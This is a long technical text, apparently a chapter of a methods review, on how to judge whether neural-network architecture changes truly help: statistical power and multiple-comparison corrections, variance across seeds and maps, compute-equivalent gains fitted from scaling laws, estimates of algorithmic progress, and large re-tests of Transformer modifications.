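If a team tries 20 useless changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing as an improvement, the chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With two-sided tests at the 5% level, half of the false results are apparent losses, so that chance falls to 40%.

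The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each is 0.25%, which raises the 15.7 in the sample-size rule to about 30. At σ = 0.0082, detecting a gap of 0.01 then takes 21 runs of each design instead of 11. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one to each subsequent p-value, stopping at the first failure, so it is never less sensitive than Bonferroni's.

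Hu and colleagues made six comparisons between weight matrices with and without orthogonality constraints. Constraining blocks of 32 rows gave a higher loss with every seed at all three training budgets. After a Bonferroni correction for the six tests, the difference remained significant at the two larger budgets but not at the smallest.

Comparing all 20 changes with the same few baseline runs adds another problem, because one unlucky baseline makes many changes look good at once. In their re-test of Transformer modifications, Zhao and colleagues therefore judged gains against a measured noise floor, the spread among runs of the same model that differ only in seed.

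### Separating the sources of noise

The agents in *Memory or a Clock?* search for a red ball in a small grid world. They see only the squares in front of them and have 32 steps to pick it up. One agent uses an LSTM and the other an MLP, which has no memory. Over 30 seeds, the LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%.

An agent's score depends on its training seed, on the maps it plays and on chance during the test, because the agents choose their actions partly at random. Reveron-Fonseca replayed every saved network three more times and used the results to split the variance. For a comparison on *m* maps with *r* plays of each, the variance between seeds is

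*V* = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/*m* + σ²(play)/(*mr*)

The middle term reflects that some seeds do better on particular maps. More maps shrink the last two terms and more plays shrink only the last, but neither reduces the first. The table gives the number of paired seeds needed to detect a gap, with one play per map:

| Measure | Gap of 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after training | 43 | 11 | 3 |
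| Average success rate over the whole of training | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Whether the agent "acquired" the task (yes or no) | 369 | 93 | 24 |

An agent counted as having acquired the task if its success rate passed a threshold at two checks in a row. Replaying the same saved networks changed this result for 8 of the 30 LSTM agents. Playing each map three times reduces the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap in the share of agents that acquire the task from 93 to 46, but for final success it reduces the number only from 11 to 9. Average success over training needs the fewest seeds to detect a gap of a given size, but the LSTM's lead on that measure was only 5.8 points, compared with 25.1 for final success.

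These numbers apply to one fixed set of 64 maps. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds on that set, but 178 for the estimate to hold for maps in general, because the choice of maps adds error. With only 64 maps, no number of seeds is enough to estimate the MLP's own success rate that precisely for maps in general.

The study then tested whether memory explained the gap, since the LSTM also had 3.9 times as many parameters. Before these runs, Reveron-Fonseca had decided that the LSTM needed to lead a size-matched MLP that also received the current time step by at least 15 points. On 64 new maps, held out until the analysis was fixed, the lead was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 6.0. This was statistically significant even after Holm's correction, but far below the 15 points needed to support the claim that memory explained the gap. In a follow-up comparison, extra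 width alone added 3.2 points to the MLP, while the time step added 26.6. The study covers one task and very small networks, and Reveron-Fonseca labels the follow-up exploratory because the idea for it came after seeing some of the results.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of settings all affect results markedly. Their ideal experiment repeats everything for each run, including the tuning and the split of the data into training and test sets, but this takes far too much compute in practice. Tuning once and then varying as many of the other sources as possible came much closer to the ideal than varying only the initial weights, and it used 51 times less compute than the ideal. Runs that share a data split also share any error that comes from that split, so adding more seeds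 can't average it out.

They also recommend measuring how often a run of the new design beats a run of the old one, and suggest 75% as the threshold for a meaningful gain. If the results are normally distributed, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.95σ between the means. The threshold guards against the opposite problem from low power, where a study has so many runs that even a trivial gain is statistically significant.

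### Measuring how large a gain could still be

Hu and colleagues wanted to show that right-angle constraints bring no gain. A tie alone could not show that, so they reported the largest gain that their data still allowed. In their main test they divided the rows of each weight matrix into blocks and kept the rows within each block at right angles. The control has blocks of one row, which imposes no angles. The table shows the change in loss for blocks of eight rows, in thousandths, over three seeds at 360 million parameters:

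| Training text (billions of tokens) | Average change | 95% interval | Largest gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +0.81 | −4.89 to +6.50 | 4.9 |
| 29 | +0.87 | −2.25 to +3.99 | 2.3 |
| 55 | +1.10 | −0.33 to +2.54 | 0.3 |

An ordinary report would describe all three rows as "no significant difference", but they support very different claims. At the smallest budget, doubling the control's training steps lowers its loss by 0.062. The data can't exclude a gain worth about 5.6% more training steps at that budget, while at the largest budget the limit is about half a percent. The interval at the largest budget is narrow partly because the three differences were close together, which can happen by chance with three seeds. These limits apply only to C4. On code and scientific text, most of the intervals were wider than ±0.08.

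An equivalence test supports a similar claim within a margin the researcher chooses. Monea and colleagues compared two control designs that had similar losses but very different memory needs. They tested the hypotheses that the first was worse by more than 0.01 and that it was better by more than 0.01. They rejected both, so they could call the designs equivalent within that margin.

### When a large run can happen only once

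Repeating large runs is expensive. At Allen-Zhu's estimate of $100,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model, 11 runs of each of two designs would cost $2.2 million. Hu and colleagues used three seeds for nearly every model up to 3.1 billion parameters, but note that two related papers with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters used one run per method.

Instead of repeating every run, researchers can measure the noise on a smaller model. Monea and colleagues trained models at five sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters with a single seed, and called repeating them all "computationally prohibitive". They ran three seeds only at 131 million parameters, where their design beat an ordinary Transformer by 0.050 and a control with the same FLOPs by 0.015, with a spread of about 0.003.

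If the spread at 1.7 billion parameters were twice as large, the lead of 0.068 over the ordinary Transformer would still be more than eight times the typical difference between two runs. The lead of 0.020 over the control with equal FLOPs would be only about 2.5 times that difference. But the lead over this control was between 0.019 and 0.021 at all five sizes, which would rarely happen by chance. A size sweep therefore provides some of the evidence that repeated seeds would.

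Researchers can also use noise estimates from models others have trained. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine seeds to an existing family of open language models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. Training was generally very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. The sample-size rule assumes that results vary smoothly around an average, so it doesn't cover such runs. In one of Hu and colleagues' configurations with 1.3 billion parameters, one of the three seeds diverged, and an average over the two successful runs would hide the failure.

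Noise estimates transfer poorly between models that were trained differently. The spread in Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models would be misleading if applied to Hu and colleagues' models of nearly the same size. An estimate from small models is most useful when the training recipe, the test and the amount of training text per parameter match those of the larger models.

The other substitute uses the last checkpoints of a single run, which require no extra training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters for *Signal and Noise*, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the spread among the final checkpoints of a run was closely related to the spread among initialisations (R² = 0.82) and among data orders (R² = 0.86). About 20 checkpoints gave a reasonably stable estimate for most benchmarks.

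The correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but it doesn't mean the two spreads are equal. All the checkpoints of a run share its initial weights and data order, so comparing them can't show whether the whole run was lucky. The learning rate also usually shrinks towards the end of training, which makes the last checkpoints nearly identical. In the three-phase model with 5.5 million parameters, perplexity changed by only about 0.003 over the last thousand steps, while the standard deviation among five seeds was 0.046.

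## Measuring a gain across compute budgets

Repeated runs can show that a gain is real at one size, but not whether it holds at other sizes. The ranking of graph networks changed between a small and a large parameter budget, and similar reversals happen among language models. To find out whether a design will still outperform the baseline at a larger scale, researchers therefore train both at several compute budgets and estimate how much more compute the baseline would need to match its performance.

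### The best design can change with scale

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models from ten families, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Every model trained on web text for 524,288 steps with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, then trained further on language-understanding tasks. The table gives the loss on web text for four of the designs. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search, the Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, and the gated Transformer adds a gate to the feed-forward layers.

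| Size | Plain Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer | Gated Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.88 | 2.35 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 1.97 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.23 | 1.71 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 1.56 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | not listed | 1.49 |

The Evolved Transformer is 0.02 ahead at the smallest size and 0.06 behind at the largest, where it also uses 12% more FLOPs. The lead comes from a single pair of runs and could be noise, but the deficit is harder to dismiss. The Performer's deficit grows from 0.41 to 0.55, so testing it only at the smallest size would underestimate the gap at larger sizes.

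The gated Transformer's lead shrinks from 0.12 to nothing as the models grow, but this alone doesn't show that it is another design that scales poorly. The gated model has about 60% more parameters than the plain one at the tiny size and slightly fewer at XL. Its early lead may therefore come partly from the extra parameters, and the lead may shrink partly because that surplus does. Models in a size sweep still need to be matched at each size.

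Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each design's performance against FLOPs. The plain Transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the gated version, 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for the Performer. But the gated version had a lower loss than the plain Transformer at four of the five sizes, so the design with the steepest slope isn't necessarily the best at a given size.

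The experiment is better evidence that rankings change with scale than that the plain Transformer scales best. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones saw far less text per parameter. The training recipe closely followed one made for an ordinary Transformer, which may have favoured the plain Transformer. Tay and colleagues say that they scaled up the largest Switch Transformer poorly and that it is not representative. They add that people who will never train a model with billions of parameters can reasonably choose a design that performs best only at small sizes.

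### Converting a lower loss into compute

A gap of 0.02 in loss is hard to interpret by itself, because closing it takes more compute at some scales than at others. The *compute-equivalent gain*, also called a compute multiplier, is the factor by which the baseline's training compute must grow to match the new model's loss. A gain of 1.2 means that the baseline would need 20% more compute. The saving reported for SMELT's looped models was measured this way.

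The calculation needs a scaling law for the baseline:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + α*C*^(−γ)

Here *C* is training compute and *L*∞ is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however much compute the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss is the *reducible loss*. The constant α sets the height of the curve, and γ sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

Suppose both models train with compute *C*. The baseline reaches a loss of *L*₀ and the new model a lower loss of *L*₁. Let *C*′ be the compute at which the baseline would also reach *L*₁. The scaling law gives two equations:

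*L*₀ − *L*∞ = α*C*^(−γ)

*L*₁ − *L*∞ = α*C*′^(−γ)

Dividing one by the other removes α, and solving for the ratio of compute gives the gain:

*C*′/*C* = [(*L*₀ − *L*∞)/(*L*₁ − *L*∞)]^(1/γ)

If the new model cuts the reducible loss by 1%, the gain is 0.99^(−1/γ). With γ = 0.1, this is 0.99^(−10) = 1.106, which is equivalent to about 10.6% more compute. With γ = 0.05, it is 0.99^(−20) = 1.223, or about 22% more. Exponents for language models are usually this small, so a small change in loss corresponds to a much larger percentage change in compute.

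For small gaps, the formula simplifies to

gain − 1 ≈ (*L*₀ − *L*₁)/[γ(*L*₀ − *L*∞)]

The denominator is the slope of the baseline's curve when compute is on a logarithmic axis. It measures how much the loss falls each time compute grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

### How far the estimate depends on the fit

*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure the effect of a very small architectural change. Many Transformers encode word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. RoPE fixes each pair's rotation rate, but LeRoPE learns the rates during training. This adds only 32 parameters at every model size tested, so a difference in model size can't explain a gain.

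The experiment compared LeRoPE with ordinary RoPE at five model sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, using 20 tokens of training text per parameter. At each of the three smallest sizes, separate searches found the same best learning rate for both versions. LeRoPE had the lower loss at every size, and at the largest size ordinary RoPE would need 3.4% more compute to match it.

Karypis and colleagues then checked how the estimate changes with *L*∞. They fixed *L*∞ at several values, fitted α and γ to the five RoPE models, and calculated the gain from each fit:

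| Assumed *L*∞ | Fitted γ | Typical error of the fit | Gain at 52 million | Gain at 608 million | Gain at 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.0038 | 4.3% | 6.9% | −1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.0018 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.641 (best fit) | 0.057 | 0.0005 | 6.4% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.062 | 0.0022 | 7.5% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.069 | 0.0055 | 9.0% | −0.3% | 11.8% |

Every row fits the five points to within 0.006, but the estimated gain at the largest size ranges from −1.8% to 11.8%. The negative values can't be right, since LeRoPE had the lower loss at every size. Five points are too few to determine three constants when changing the seed alone can change a loss by 0.001 or 0.002.

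The uncertain exponent causes very little of this spread, despite what the example with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 might suggest. A fit with a lower γ also has a lower *L*∞, so the same gap in loss is a smaller share of the reducible loss. At 608 million parameters, the baseline's loss was 2.630 and the gap was 0.0051. The slope γ(*L*₀ − *L*∞) is 0.117 in the first row of the table and 0.112 in the last, so the simplified formula gives a gain of 4.4% or 4.5%.

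Most of the spread arises because the fitted curve misses the baseline's measured losses. If the curve passes 0.003 below the baseline's actual loss at some size, the fit makes the baseline look better than it is by about as much as LeRoPE improves on it. Starting from the measured loss and using the fit only for its slope avoids this problem, but not when extrapolating far beyond the data, where the result depends heavily on γ and *L*∞.

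Karypis and colleagues avoided the fit by joining the baseline's measured points with straight lines. Because the loss curve flattens as compute grows, a straight line between two points lies above the true curve, which makes the baseline look worse than it is and exaggerates the compute it needs. The error is large on an ordinary compute axis when neighbouring models differ several-fold in compute. They used a logarithmic axis, where the curve is much straighter, which gives a gain of 4.7% for the 608-million model. An ordinary axis gives about 12%.

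The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of curve. RoPE's base setting controls how slowly the slowest pairs rotate, and the size sweep used the standard value of 10,000. At 217 million parameters, Karypis and colleagues also tried 500,000, a value used for long-context models. This cut LeRoPE's lead, averaged over three seeds, from 0.0066 to 0.0027, or from a gain of about 5% to about 2%. Their headline gain of 3.4% is therefore over a baseline that a different base would have improved. It also comes from one run of each version, with a learning rate extrapolated from the smaller models.

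Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) used the same method to measure a larger gain in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*. Their design extends mixture of experts to attention, so that each token uses only some of several parallel attention operators. They trained a dense Transformer, an ordinary mixture of experts, and their own design at four sizes each, and fitted the three-constant law to each architecture. At the largest size, the ordinary mixture of experts would need 1.22 times as much compute to match the new design, and the dense Transformer would need 4.1 times as much.

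The figure of 4.1 requires extrapolating the dense curve to about four times the compute of its largest run. The dense models also trained on 50 tokens per parameter, well above the 20 or so that suits them best, so a larger dense model trained on less text would probably have needed less than 4.1 times the compute. The figure of 1.22 depends on which operations count as FLOPs. Chu and colleagues included the attention comparisons, which their design reduces. Without them, the new design uses 4–8% more FLOPs than the baselines, and the gain shrinks by at least that much.

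### ArchSpace's ladder of budgets

ArchSpace, the public platform that Wang and colleagues released in November 2026, standardizes this kind of comparison. A contributor first tests a new architecture against a baseline at five budgets: 10¹⁸, 3×10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3×10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. Both designs use the same data, tokenizer and validation text. The new design counts as an improvement if its curve of lowest loss against compute lies on the frontier of the best results.

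The contributor can choose how much to re-tune the new design:

| Setting | What the contributor tunes for the new design | Training runs | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size come from the baseline | 5 | 1.4×10²⁰ |
| 2 | Model size and amount of text, at four to six sizes per budget | 20–30 | 6–9×10²⁰ |
| 3 | Also learning rate and batch size, for example on a 4×4 grid | 320–480 | 0.9–1.4×10²² |

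The compute column is the sum of the five budgets, and the largest budget accounts for about 70% of it. Setting 1 suits small changes to the baseline. For a very different design, the borrowed settings may give the baseline an advantage because they were made for it. Setting 3 removes most of that bias but uses up to a hundred times as much compute.

Wang and colleagues fitted scaling laws for two baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, which differ in how they mix full attention with layers that use less compute. They then tested the laws, without refitting, on four larger runs with budgets up to about ten times the largest used in the fit. The predicted loss was within 0.5% of the measured loss in all four runs.

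An error of 0.5% is still large compared with most architectural gains. In the largest of the four runs, the predicted loss was too low by 0.012. Between that run and the next largest OLMo3 run, the loss fell by about 0.104 for each *e*-fold increase in compute, so the error is equivalent to about 12% more compute. That is accurate enough to detect a design that wastes half its compute, but not to confirm LeRoPE's 3.4% gain from predictions alone.

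How well a scaling law fits also depends on its form. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 law adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of training text. When Wang and colleagues fitted it to the best run at each size and budget, its average error was 0.48% for Qwen3.5 and 0.62% for OLMo3. A version that lets the two terms interact had an average error of 0.13% for Qwen3.5 and 0.11% for OLMo3.

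In a second phase, the contributor trains a billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, and then on 10 billion tokens of longer documents. This tests whether the gain persists over much longer training, with about 130 tokens per parameter for Qwen3.5 compared with about 10 in the longest ladder runs of that size. It also makes practical tests possible.

The best learning rate did not carry over to the longer run. With a batch of about 4 million tokens, the fitted law predicted a best rate of 0.0008 for Qwen3.5, but the best of those tested was 0.003. The final loss was 2.512 at the predicted rate and 2.488 at the better one. That gap of 0.024 is several times the gain from LeRoPE, so a new design tested only at its predicted rate could lose to a tuned baseline because of the learning rate alone.

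The ranking also depended on when the runs were compared. Each run held its learning rate constant, then lowered it over the last 20% of training. Just before the decay, the run with the predicted rate had the lowest loss of the 11 recipes, and the run with a rate of 0.003 ranked eighth. After the decay, the 0.003 run ranked first and the run with the predicted rate ranked last. All the recipes were for one architecture, but the same reversal could happen between two architectures with different best learning rates. ArchSpace therefore requires contributors to compare only finished runs.

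Tuning Qwen3.5 for the second phase used about 1.6×10²² FLOPs, roughly eleven times as many as one run with the chosen recipe. OLMo3 used the same recipe without its own search, so the platform's scores don't fairly compare the two baselines. Wang and colleagues published baselines, fitted laws and a procedure, but have not yet used them to judge a new architecture.

### When the gain grows with compute

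Writing the gain as a single number assumes that both designs improve at the same rate as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treated it as a function of compute. They trained LSTMs and modern Transformers of various sizes on web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 for both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

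The fitted exponents explain the change. The Transformer's γ was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so the Transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to get from a reducible loss of 3.4 to 2.5, and the LSTM needs about 98 times as much. The ratio between the two designs therefore grows about 3.6-fold over that stretch. In general, if the new design has exponent γ′ and the baseline has γ, the gain grows with the new design's compute as

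*C*^(γ′/γ − 1)

With these exponents the power is 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale.

When a gain varies with compute, it also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. By the published fits, an LSTM needs about 3,600 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3×10²² FLOPs, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. If the LSTM is trained with 1.3×10²² FLOPs instead, a Transformer can match it with about 1/365 as much compute. Both ratios are correct for the same two curves, so a paper has to state which model's budget it fixed.

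The LSTM's curve is less well supported than the Transformer's. By the 6*ND* rule, the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, but the fit implies that an LSTM needs closer to 10¹⁸ to reach a reducible loss of 2.5. The 29-fold figure therefore probably relies on extending the LSTM's line beyond its data. The LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the Transformer. However, Gundlach and colleagues did improve the LSTM baseline. Removing the dropout that Melis and colleagues had recommended lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and one layer worked better than two.

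Most changes to Transformers since 2017 had much smaller effects. Gundlach and colleagues swapped one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a total loss of 5.3. Rotary position encoding gave a gain of 1.44 over the original encoding, a gated activation gave 1.17, and moving the normalisation step ahead of each layer gave 1.87. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

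These gains do not multiply. Judging by the separate tests, undoing four of the changes together should have lost a factor of 3.55, but the measured loss was a factor of 1.33. With the switch from LSTM to Transformer included, the separate gains implied a total of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing a component does more damage in a system built around it than in the older system where it was introduced. An ablation would then attribute to the component part of what the rest of the design contributes.

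The size of the shortfall depends on how the total is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from the fitted curves, while individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9. The measured total is below the product with both methods, but for the four Transformer changes the shortfall is modest with one method and large with the other.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measures the gain across the whole field rather than for one design. It fits a scaling law to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 whose sizes, training data and scores on standard texts are known. In this law, a model's effective parameters and effective data grow by a constant percentage each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated over nine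 years, this is about a 22,000-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000 as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. Small differences in the rate also matter over nine years. The preferred model's central estimate of 8.4 months gives about 7,400, and the ends of its interval, 4.5 and 14.3 months, give about 17 million and 190.

Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They also warn that the extrapolation ignores scale, since some innovations help only large models and some older designs are more efficient at small sizes. The effects of better algorithms and bigger training runs are hard to separate because the two arrived together, and the method can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text.

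*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises a more serious problem. The annual rate of progress is the yearly improvement in loss that scale doesn't explain, divided by the improvement from more data. If teams with better algorithms tend to use less data, the estimated benefit of more data will be too small and progress will look too fast. The note's first-pass estimate is that this overstates the rate about ninefold.

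Gundlach and colleagues take this to mean about ten times less progress. But the ratio is an annual growth rate, so a ninefold error across the whole estimate would reduce 22,000 to about 3, rather than to a ninth of its value. That correction is too large, because they measured a gain of 7.9 directly, even in very small models. The bias may still be substantial.

Their own experiments suggest a different explanation of the gap. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, they measured a gain of 7.9 from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. Multiplying this by other papers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers gives about 76, which probably overstates the total gain, since separate gains tend not to multiply. Even so, 76 is hundreds of times smaller than 22,000.

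They then extended the fitted curves to the 2023 budget and got 3,360. The parts are:

| Change | Extrapolated gain at 1.3×10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 |
| Switch to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The second comes from a formula instead of an experiment, and it shows that a gain can be large at high budgets but hard to detect in small tests. The formula gives a gain of only 1.07 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 1.2 at 10²⁰, but 3.7 at the 2023 budget. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule, which Gundlach and colleagues can't confirm for many models.

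If this account is right, most of the 22,000-fold gain was available only to organisations that were also increasing their compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone who kept training with about 10¹⁶ FLOPs would have gained perhaps 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law predicts over ten years.

The rate of progress also depends on the reference model. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to gain about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows a constant twofold gain when measured against dense Transformers.

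The figure of 3,360 is no more reliable than 22,000, because it depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude in compute from models with at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the fitted coefficient α fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also changes the losses at the compute levels where they had data, so the narrower range is fairer. They say that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as thoroughly as Transformers, and that better settings could change the LSTM's exponent.

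The two studies also disagree about where the gain came from. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain over a pool of older designs at a factor of 6.6 (interval 3.2 to 28.2) at 10²² FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues put it at over 1,000 at about the same budget, once the models are sized well. Ho and colleagues' preferred model gives every architecture the same exponents, so it has little ability to capture an advantage that grows with scale, and such growth can appear as an effect of time instead.

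Small-scale progress need not always be slow, even if large-scale algorithms dominated the past decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but points out that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because compute was growing. With fixed compute, they might have found better ways to use small runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as weak evidence against extrapolating past progress.

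### Lower loss and greater ability

All these gains are measured in validation loss, which is a convenient measure because it changes smoothly with compute. It is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In Tay and colleagues' experiment, three very different models had the same loss of 1.61. Their accuracies after further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, were far apart:

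| Model | Loss on web text | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, Large | 1.61 | 78.3% |
| Funnel Transformer, XL | 1.61 | 68.0% |
| MLP-Mixer, XL | 1.61 | 58.9% |

Computing the compute-equivalent gain between these three from equal losses would mean treating them as equally good and comparing only their budgets. Converting loss to compute is safest between similar designs, such as RoPE and LeRoPE, where models with the same loss are likely to have similar abilities.

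Practical tests also have problems at small scale. Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen3.5 recipe with the lowest loss was not the best on any of several benchmarks. But many of those scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the differences between recipes may be mostly noise. After the extra 10 billion tokens of longer documents, the same model's average score rose from 27.9 to 46.3. A comparison at the earlier stage would have given little indication of which design would end up more capable.

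*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark capability instead of loss, by finding models that match an earlier model's ability with less compute. Benchmark capability is closer to what users care about, but the method can't yet show whether the gains depend on scale, because too few of its starting models span several orders of magnitude in training compute.

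## Large re-tests of Transformer modifications

People who propose a design usually measure its gain in their own codebase, against a baseline they chose. Research groups in 2021 and 2026 instead each tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single training pipeline. Both found no detectable gain from most of the changes. For at least two prominent changes, however, the 2026 group tested a version that differed from the original, which had produced gains in its inventors' experiments.

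### 51 variants at 223 million parameters

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, investigated why so few of the changes to the Transformer proposed since 2017 had been widely adopted. Their baseline was a Transformer with 223 million parameters, a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder. They trained it and every variant to fill gaps in web text, using about 34 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each model on SuperGLUE, article summarisation and closed-book question answering. They trained separate copies to translate English into German.

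To measure noise, they ran every variant five times for the first eighth of training. At that point the baseline's loss was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Of the 51 variants in their main table, only eight beat the baseline by more than twice that standard deviation. Four of the eight use a gated feed-forward layer, and one uses a simpler normalisation called RMSNorm. The other three store about two to five times as many parameters as the baseline.

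| Variant | Parameters (millions) | Operations, relative to baseline | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 1.0 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU (gated feed-forward) | 223 | 1.0 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| RMSNorm | 223 | 1.0 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| 18 thinner layers per stack | 223 | 1.0 | 3.38 | 1.831 | 76.45 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 1.5 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 |
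| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 1.1 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.67 |
| Transparent attention | 223 | 1.0 | 3.33 | 1.874 | 54.31 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 3.6 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 |

Narang and colleagues tried to keep either the parameters or the operations of each variant close to the baseline's, and they name two exceptions. The Universal Transformer used 3.6 times the baseline's operations, but it already had so few parameters that they thought it unfair to shrink it further. Product key memory, which looks up stored vectors, should need few extra operations, but an inefficient implementation raised the count to 35 times the baseline's. Their table also shows a third exception, which they don't mention. The Weighted Transformer has 26% more parameters and 6.4 times the operations, yet its loss was still higher than the baseline's.

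They sorted the changes that helped into three groups:

- Small changes, such as a different activation function, a different normalisation or separate vocabulary tables for input and output.
- Changes that add parameters or slow the model down, such as the Switch Transformer, the mixture of softmaxes (which combines several output distributions) and deeper networks.
- Changes invented in Mesh TensorFlow, the codebase they used. These are mixtures of experts, the Switch Transformer and the Synthesizer, which replaces or supplements attention with patterns that don't depend on comparing tokens.

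The experiment can't separate the effect of the codebase from the effect of size. The last group's results suggest that a change works best in the code where its inventors developed it, but every successful member of that group also has more parameters than the baseline. The Synthesizers that helped have 9–31% more.

Narang and colleagues measured noise only for the loss early in training, and ran the full training and the later tasks once per variant. The baseline's single SuperGLUE run was probably unlucky, so small gains on that task are weak evidence. On SuperGLUE, 28 of the 51 variants beat the baseline. All four alternative shapes with the same parameter count, both deeper and shallower, beat it by 1.9 to 4.8 points, though three of them had a higher loss. Switching the activation function from ReLU to GELU left the final loss unchanged at 1.838 but raised the SuperGLUE score by 4.1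 points.

A modification's effect can also depend on the rest of the model. In the main comparison by Narang and colleagues, sharing one vocabulary table between the decoder's input and output raised the SuperGLUE score by 3.2 points. When they repeated the comparison with a different way of encoding word order, the same change made almost no difference.

### Tuning the Universal Transformer

Narang and colleagues trained every variant with settings that suited the baseline, so they checked how much tuning could change the result for one variant, the Universal Transformer. They chose it because its inventors had reported that it beat the ordinary Transformer, and because it has many settings to adjust. With the shared settings, its loss after an eighth of training was 2.40, compared with the baseline's 2.182.

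They tried 25 configurations, varying the number of times the model repeats its layer, the gating, the learning-rate schedule and the width. Only two improved on the starting point. Both made the model slightly larger and cut the number of repeats from 16 to 2, which removes most of the looping that defines the design. The best loss was 2.265, still far above the baseline's.

This sweep is decent evidence against the Universal Transformer in this setting, but 25 trials is a small search compared with the roughly 1,500 that Melis and colleagues' tuner ran for one LSTM. The sweep also covers only one of the 51 variants, so it can't show that tuning would have failed for the others.

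### 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent ran a similar comparison in 2026 on the 1.2-billion-parameter Transformer from the earlier worked example. They count 20 modifications, but one of these is the unmodified baseline. Their baseline already has SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the changes that helped in 2021, so it is harder to beat.

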